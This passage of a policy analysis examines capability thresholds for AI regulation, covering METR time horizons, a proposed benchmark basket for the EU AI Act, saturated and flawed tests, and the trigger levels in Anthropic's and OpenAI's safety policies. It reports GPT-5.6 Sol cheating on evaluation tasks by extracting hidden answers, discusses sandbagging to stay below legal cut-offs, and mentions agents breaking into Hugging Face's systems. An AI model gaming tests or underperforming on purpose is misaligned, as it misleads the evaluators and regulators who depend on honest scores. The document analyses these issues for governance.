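| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 15.2 / 10.8 / 8.6 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 28.4 / 16.6 / 11.3 hours | 11.3 (5 to 40), 71 (13 to 11,400) or over 270 hours |

The first two models exceeded even the fastest forecast, which favours a short doubling time. But every forecast for them lies inside METR's interval, so the measurements can't rule out the slowest trend. METR had first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which exceeded the forecasts by more than the corrected figure does. The newsletter Understanding AI said the apparent acceleration in that period might be real or a statistical artefact.

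Even people who follow the data closely underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. On the 2019 to 2025 trend, the leading model would have had a time horizon somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview came close to or passed that level in the spring.

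A forecast also depends on the assumption that the present rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute. METR prefers a plain exponential to an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A forum analysis makes a broader complaint in its title, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The choice of curve matters little for a deadline a few months away, but over two or three years it can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

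Under the fastest forecast, a model would have reached a 40-hour time horizon in August 2026. Nobody has published a measurement that could confirm this. METR last added a model to its time-horizon page on 8 May and lists no new time-horizon release among its updates up to 5 November. The longest of the current tasks takes under 30 hours, so even a new measurement on them could show 40 hours only by extending the fitted curve.

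### When has a model passed the level?

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For Mythos Preview it reports "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Because the whole interval lies between 8 and 60 hours, we could say with reasonable confidence that the model had passed a level set at 8 hours but not one set at 60. For levels within the interval, such as 16 or 40 hours, we can't tell from these data whether the model has passed.

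That undecided range spans a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. At METR's three doubling times, it equals between eight and 17 months of progress. A rule therefore has to specify what counts as an exceedance, and the choice has a price in time:

- If duties begin when the lower end of the interval passes the level, false alarms are rare. With an interval like Mythos Preview's, though, the rule takes effect three to six months after the central estimate reaches the level.
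- If they begin when the upper end passes it, the rule takes effect five to 12 months before the central estimate gets there, and covers some models that are well below the level.
- Using the central estimate avoids both delays, but for a model exactly at the level it is close to a coin toss.

The right choice among these depends on whether missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless one. A statistician can calculate the delay, but the legislature has to decide which error is worse.

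Better data would narrow the range. When METR doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the improvement lasts only until models catch up with the new tasks. Opus 4.6 completed, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours.

The interval also leaves out possible errors in the choice of curve and in the task lengths. It reflects only chance variation in which tasks METR included and how each attempt went. For Opus 4.6, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Using only the private tasks gives about 7 hours instead of 12, and allowing for errors in the task lengths might lower the estimate by 25% to 40%. METR finds that such changes mostly stay inside the interval, which supports the interval, but whether the model has crossed a level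 between 7 and 12 hours can still depend on these choices.

It is easier to tell whether one model is ahead of another than whether either has passed a fixed threshold. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for overlapping even though Sonnet is obviously better. In METR's older data the intervals barely overlap, at 2.5 to 9.7 minutes for GPT-4 and 9.5 to 34 minutes for Sonnet. The two models also attempted largely the same tasks, so an unlucky choice of tasks affects both, and comparing them task by task removes much of that shared error. A rule based on distance from the leading model could use such comparisons, but a rule based on a fixed number of hours can't.

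More tasks wouldn't settle how to score cheating, which greatly changes the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours but leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

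Sol falls below a 40-hour threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two. The usual rule is sensible if the threshold is about useful work, since a customer doesn't want a program that only appears to pass its tests. It makes less sense if the threshold is about danger. A model that finds and exploits a weakness in its test environment has shown a skill that a regulator might well want to know about, but scoring the exploit as a failure lowers the model's measured capability.

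METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was probably the best judgement available, but an evaluator who uses the trend to judge a new model will be slow to recognise the first model that departs from it.

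## Benchmark scores as legal cut-offs

METR and Epoch AI built their series to track progress, and no law attaches duties to either one. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a capability measure meant for legal use. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the proposed method would base that comparison on test scores instead of training compute. The Joint Research Centre released the proposal in October 2025 in the same collection as the study by Erben and colleagues. Like that study, it is advice from outside experts and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

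### Turning several tests into one number

The proposed basket has six benchmarks. Four of them consist of separate questions or short exercises:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each
- GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 65%
- MATH Level 5, the 1,324 hardest problems in a collection from mathematics competitions
- HumanEval, short programming exercises

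The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can use software tools to fix bugs in real programs or do machine-learning engineering. Hobbhahn and colleagues would use only part of each to save money, such as 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. As a rough guide, they consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days.

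Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores using principal component analysis (PCA). The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst first rescales every column to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that no test dominates just because its scores are more spread out. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights required to add up to one. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, this sum mostly reflects what the tests have in common, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.

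They tried this on 33 models and the first four tests. The best weighted sum accounted for 69% of the variance, compared with 25% if the tests had been unrelated. Converted back to ordinary scores between 0 and 1, it is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The four tests have nearly equal weights after rescaling. GPQA has the largest coefficient here because its scores varied least, so a ten-point gain on it is more unusual than on the others. A plain average of the four scores would put the same eight models above GPT-4o, and Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar average as a simpler alternative.

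The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which gives 0.99.

### The trial on 33 models

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
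| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The benchmark cut-off and the compute threshold classify some models differently. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B exceed the cut-off, although their developers trained them with less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much compute to train but falls below the cut-off.

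R1, the best-known example of a strong model trained with little compute, came 31st of 33. It repeatedly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer, and its GPQA score is far below the 25% that guessing would give. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, is listed at 73.3% on MATH Level 5, slightly above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures, and they filled in a few missing scores statistically. The trial still shows how easily a testing mistake could exempt a leading model.

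They also tested how stable the ranking is, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.97, and errors of 5 points gave 0.91. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93. Even when they calculated the weights from only three randomly chosen models, tau averaged 0.81.

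They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. But most of those pairs compare models of very different ability, while a legal cut-off depends on the few models near it. With errors of 2.5 points on each test, the combined score has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Mistral Large would then score above 0.99 about a third of the time.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in three steps to avoid running every test on every model. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt. The rest take GPQA Diamond, with a minimum score of 40%, and MATH Level 5, with a minimum of 45%. Only models that pass both of these steps take the remaining tests. The percentages are illustrative.

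### What the cut-off would do now

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes results for two of the four benchmarks. Its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. The top MMLU-Pro score it reports is 89.8%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025. A model with both of these scores would need only 18% on each of the other two tests, which cover mathematics and programming, to reach the cut-off and count as having high-impact capabilities.

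Much smaller models would pass too. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April 2026 that Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, scored 86% on GPQA Diamond. If it only matched GPT-4o on the other three tests, its combined score would be 2.4, which would have ranked fourth in the trial. The model is probably well below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because reaching it would have taken about 62 trillion training tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

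A cut-off that nearly every serious new model exceeds cannot pick out the most advanced ones. It also defeats the purpose of the three-step procedure, which saves money only by exempting weak models early. If no model is exempted in the first two steps, every developer has to run the expensive tests.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected GPT-4o to become outdated and wrote that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. But the regulator can't keep raising the reference on the same tests. A perfect score on all four is 4.90, and as models approach it, the differences between them shrink to a few questions. On GPQA Diamond, Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is about two questions out of 198.

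### Saturation

Harder tests can become saturated just as quickly. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated. A cut-off of 50% would have covered no model in July 2025, and by September 2026 it would not have distinguished the leading model from one that solved about half as many problems.

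Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. GPQA Diamond isn't saturated, because the top score is 3.7 points short of the maximum. Tier 4 isn't saturated either. Its corrected set has 43 problems, so one mistake lowers a score by 2.3 points, and three models would need perfect scores to meet the definition. The proposal lets the regulator assume a lower maximum if some of the answers in the key are wrong. The regulator would have to use that discretion often, because a test can stop separating the best models well before they reach 99%.

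### Faulty and leaked questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. Some checks required a function name that wasn't in the task description.

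That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 84%, and a cut-off of 85% would select models that had memorized answers. The three models OpenAI probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which a regulator might have mistaken for a slowdown in progress.

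OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% were broken. The best pass rate was 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed many broken ones. Some checks were so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

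The proposed basket includes SWE-bench Verified. If the 50-task version is representative, about eight of those 50 tasks are flawed. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public questions so that companies can test their own models, but public questions are the most likely to end up in training data. They suggest that regulators could also keep some test sets hidden. Epoch AI does this with Tier 4, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of those were among the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen, so there was no sign that access had helped.

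### The testing set-up

A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents a task to a model and carries out the model's actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9% and cost less to run. A legal cut-off at 80% would therefore cover Astra only if it were tested with the second harness.

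The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with reasoning effort set to none. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify the test set-up in detail. On question tests, the model would get no worked examples, reason step by step, and in most cases take the test three times. For tasks that need tools, they would require only a basic set, because they think a regulator needs to know how models compare, not the best each can do. This assumes that a better set-up helps all models about equally. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), settings much like those of the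 second harness tripled Sol's score. Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6, partly because it had less room to improve. A basic set-up could therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as underestimate them all.

Question tests are less sensitive, but their scores still vary enough to matter. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Ten points on that test add 0.33 to the combined score, which would have lifted Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini or Amazon's Nova Pro above GPT-4o in the trial.

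### Failing on purpose

Once a high score brings legal duties, a developer has a reason to make its model score low, a practice known as sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer could do this. It could train the model to do badly on the tests, or test a capable model in a way that hides its ability.

Their main answer is that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation, because customers compare models by the same benchmarks. They would also forbid developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a much better result with the method the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result would count.

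The reputational argument is weaker than it looks, because a company could advertise results from its best set-up and report lower ones from the regulator's basic set-up, and customers would see only the advertised results. Re-running the tests guards better against a badly conducted test, but it can't reveal an ability that training has suppressed. Hidden questions might, since a model trained to fail the public questions would probably do better on new ones.

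Cheating is also easier when the cut-off is close to a model's true score. Leading models score near 90% on MMLU-Pro, so one would have to get an extra quarter of the questions wrong to fall below the first step's 65% cut-off, and people would notice. If the regulator raises the cut-off to keep up with the best models, a few deliberate mistakes may be enough, and no statistical test could distinguish them from bad luck.

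### Whether six months is fast enough

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, cut-offs and testing instructions every six months. Each update would drop saturated tests, and the regulator would move the cut-off so that it separates the most advanced group of models from the next-best model.

That is fast enough for an established test. The best GPQA Diamond score in the trial, which used February 2025 data, was 71.7%. Astra scored 96.3% by autumn 2026, an average rise of about eight points every six months, or 0.25 in the combined score. A regulator could correct for a rise of that size at each review.

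Scores on newer tests rise much faster. The best score on SWE-bench Pro went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If it rose steadily, a model would have passed a 50% cut-off in less than four months. On ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% in about three months. A regulator who relies on a test like these has to be able to replace it between reviews.

The regulator also has to keep to the schedule. The proposal appeared eight months after the data in its trial, and according to its own text, HumanEval may have been saturated by May 2025. Finding faulty questions takes longer than checking for saturation. OpenAI's first audit required more than 800 individual reviews by engineers and came 18 months after the benchmark's release, by which time a regulator on a six-month cycle would have had three chances to catch the problem. By autumn 2026 the Commission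 hadn't changed even its compute threshold, which is a single number, so there is little reason to expect it to work that quickly.

### What a linked index can repair

Replacing a test changes the scale of the combined score. If the regulator swaps HumanEval for a harder test, PCA produces new weights and the old cut-off of 0.99 becomes meaningless. The regulator can set a new cut-off by scoring a reference model, such as GPT-4o, on the new basket, but only while that model is still available and can solve some of the new tasks.

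The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links pairs of tests through the models that took both, so a legal threshold of 150 would keep roughly the same meaning after GPQA Diamond was dropped from the index. But the link needs models that score somewhere in the middle on both tests. If every model scores nearly 100% on the old test and nearly zero on the new one, the data can't show how much harder the new one is.

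The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro an ECI score of 150.5, with an interval of 147.4 to 157.3, so we couldn't be confident that it had passed 150. At the recent rate of 15.5 points a year, that interval spans almost eight months of progress, longer than the proposed review cycle.

Linking doesn't correct bad data. If flawed checks keep every model without leaked answers below 84%, an index that treats 100% as attainable will underestimate the best of them, while leaked answers will make other models look more capable than they are. The index can help find such problems, because a model that does far better on one test than on the rest is worth checking. But if answers to many tests have leaked, no single score will stand out. Treating each harness as a separate test would remove the average difference between harnesses, but not the extra advantage that one harness gives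 to particular models.

An index also can't show which level of capability is dangerous, and a protein model like ESM3 would never get past the first step of the proposed procedure. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) recommends tests of specific harms as a second trigger, to catch dangers that general ability doesn't predict. The most expensive tests would be reserved for models that are highly capable or intended for high-risk uses. He acknowledges that these tests are still immature and that fixed questions may miss unforeseen dangers. Concern for reputation discourages developers from understating their scores on ordinary benchmarks, but not on these tests, because a low score on a test of weapons knowledge is good publicity.

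## The trigger levels in AI developers' own safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety policies on specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them quickly. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while the EU never changed its compute threshold during that time. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company deals with legal requirements such as California's in separate documents.

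### What counts as a dangerous capability

The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; separately, replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
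| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: worth a capable mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
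| Sabotage by the AI itself | Has enough access and autonomy to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Under study, no threshold yet |

At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has worked out what they should be. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework covered much the same dangers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that all three companies covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action.

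The companies' thresholds differ most for AI research. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is about Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up.

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure a model's help against the tools available in a fixed year. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools a novice had in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If they compared each model with the tools available at its release, a dangerous capability could develop in small steps over successive models without any of them passing the threshold.

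The thresholds are written as descriptions, so someone has to decide which test results meet them. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been met. A critical forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's framework barely covers the tests.

### When to test

Anthropic's first policy also had a trigger for testing. Staff had to test a model again after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after three months of improvements made since its main training run. The company had to add safeguards only if these tests suggested a dangerous capability. Setting a testing trigger too low therefore leads only to some unnecessary testing, so the trigger can use a crude proxy.

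In October 2024 Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of improving their tests. The revised rule's two triggers, six months and a fourfold rise in effective compute, match fairly well. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year and rises fourfold in about six months.

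Anthropic's current policy relies mainly on regular reporting. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and its riskier internal ones. At METR's recent doubling times of 131 and 89 days, models' time horizons grow 2.6-fold or 4.1-fold in six months.

Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Unlike a date or a compute figure, these triggers depend on someone at the company making a judgement. OpenAI tests models during development and before each release that its framework covers. It wants automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper checks.

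### Anthropic: from weapons safeguards to a doubling of progress

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters against dangerous requests and stronger security for the model's weights. Since October 2024 its policy had required it to show that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, so Anthropic added the protections as a precaution, without having shown that the model could give such help.

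Earlier that month, Anthropic had also dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security requirements. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal the model.

The threshold for AI research was the next to become hard to apply. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

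Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. It also drops the threshold for entry-level research work. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the remaining one.

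That remaining threshold can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. Under the July 2026 version, the second route has these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
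- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, a 9× yearly gain in effective compute would have to rise to about 81×.

The threshold depends heavily on the choice of baseline. On Epoch AI's public index, progress averaged 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. Doubling the earlier rate gives a threshold of 16.6 points a year, which the later period almost reached, while doubling the later rate gives 31. Under Anthropic's wording, the higher figure applies if AI contributed little to the faster progress, so an acceleration with other causes raises the threshold.

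The July revision also settled that the threshold isn't met when AI only offsets a slowdown from another cause. Suppose slower growth in compute would halve the rate of progress without AI tools, and the tools restore the old rate. They have then doubled the pace of progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without ever accelerating out of control. The drawback is that AI could come to do much of the research before anyone had to act.

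Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the report with access to a private version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the private version's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from these models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already passed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

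thezvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5×. On 9 November, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

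Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research behind the models is finished. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Estimates of past progress are also too imprecise for a threshold of exactly two. The interval around METR's later figure of 1.9 extends well below and above two, so the figure can't show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. But outsiders can't easily check a finding based on forecasts, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing.

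Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic's plans for this level include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats, including those from the AI systems themselves. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report with important redactions. In the November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications".

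On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's recent internal models finished training about one to two months apart, judging by the dates in The Indian Express. At that pace, a new model could still help with its successor for a few weeks after a 14-day wait, but a 90-day wait would be longer than the gap between models.

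### OpenAI: from High to Critical in seven months

Between August and November 2025, OpenAI's best score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76%. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

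In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, was not involved, but after a few days of testing it, the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, lists the company's immediate steps. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model in which it could take actions.

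Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designates Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer. These attacks are much stronger evidence than a high score because they are what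 the definition of Critical describes.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model.

The framework's requirement to halt development had little effect. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. When it declared the model Critical, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Most of the delay therefore came from the 25 days in which OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level. I think this supports acting early, although OpenAI itself judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

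OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A rule-out test works because its tasks are easier than the dangerous capability itself. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, it can't guide someone through making a weapon, but answering them all doesn't show that a model can. As models improve, nearly all of them pass, and the saturated test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

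Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the capability, and that a model with it passes the test 99% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, then a model that passes has a 52% chance of being dangerous:

0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.52

A few years later, 90% of harmless models pass as well. The same calculation then gives 11%, so passing has told us almost nothing.

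A policy still has to specify what happens once a test is saturated. If the company must prove danger before it adds safeguards, no model gets them. If it must prove safety before leaving them off, every model gets them, including the roughly nine in ten in this example that don't need them. Requiring proof of safety is still the better choice if missing a dangerous model would do more than about eight times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one. That condition is easy to meet for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, at least while the safeguards are fairly cheap.

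OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also warns customers that its safeguards for Astra may block legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

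OpenAI later judged that the August alarm about Astra was correct, so the precautions were early but not wasted. Nobody has shown whether Claude Opus 4 needed its ASL-3 safeguards. Finding out would require a more demanding test, and Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it lacked one.

Repeated alarms also give a company a reason to change the rule. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Under the 2026 policy, the AI research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. METR's view that a crossing was plausible by 15 July would have been a serious problem under the 2024 wording, but under the 2026 wording Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the threshold had not yet been met.

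### Safety margins

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations partly in response. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that include a margin of safety, because estimates of rare disasters depend on debatable assumptions and usually give a broad range of possible values. A threshold set at a company's best guess of where the danger begins may well be too high.

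Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the dangerous level. The policy required a new test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, so a model that passed with the full buffer would still have needed 1.5 times as much to reach the dangerous level when the next test came due. But Anthropic found that its methods couldn't confidently predict how much more compute a model would need to gain a capability, and its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and asked for informal estimates instead.

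A margin fixed in compute also lasts for less time as progress accelerates. When effective compute grows 15× a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about eight months. If the pace doubles in Anthropic's sense, growth becomes 225× a year and the buffer lasts four months, but faster progress doesn't by itself shorten the time a company needs to build safeguards.

### What happens when competitors are less careful

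Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that it can't control the total risk alone. If one company stops to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast AI development proceeds, and the company that stopped may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

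The policy's firmest promises therefore depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, until it matches their precautions.

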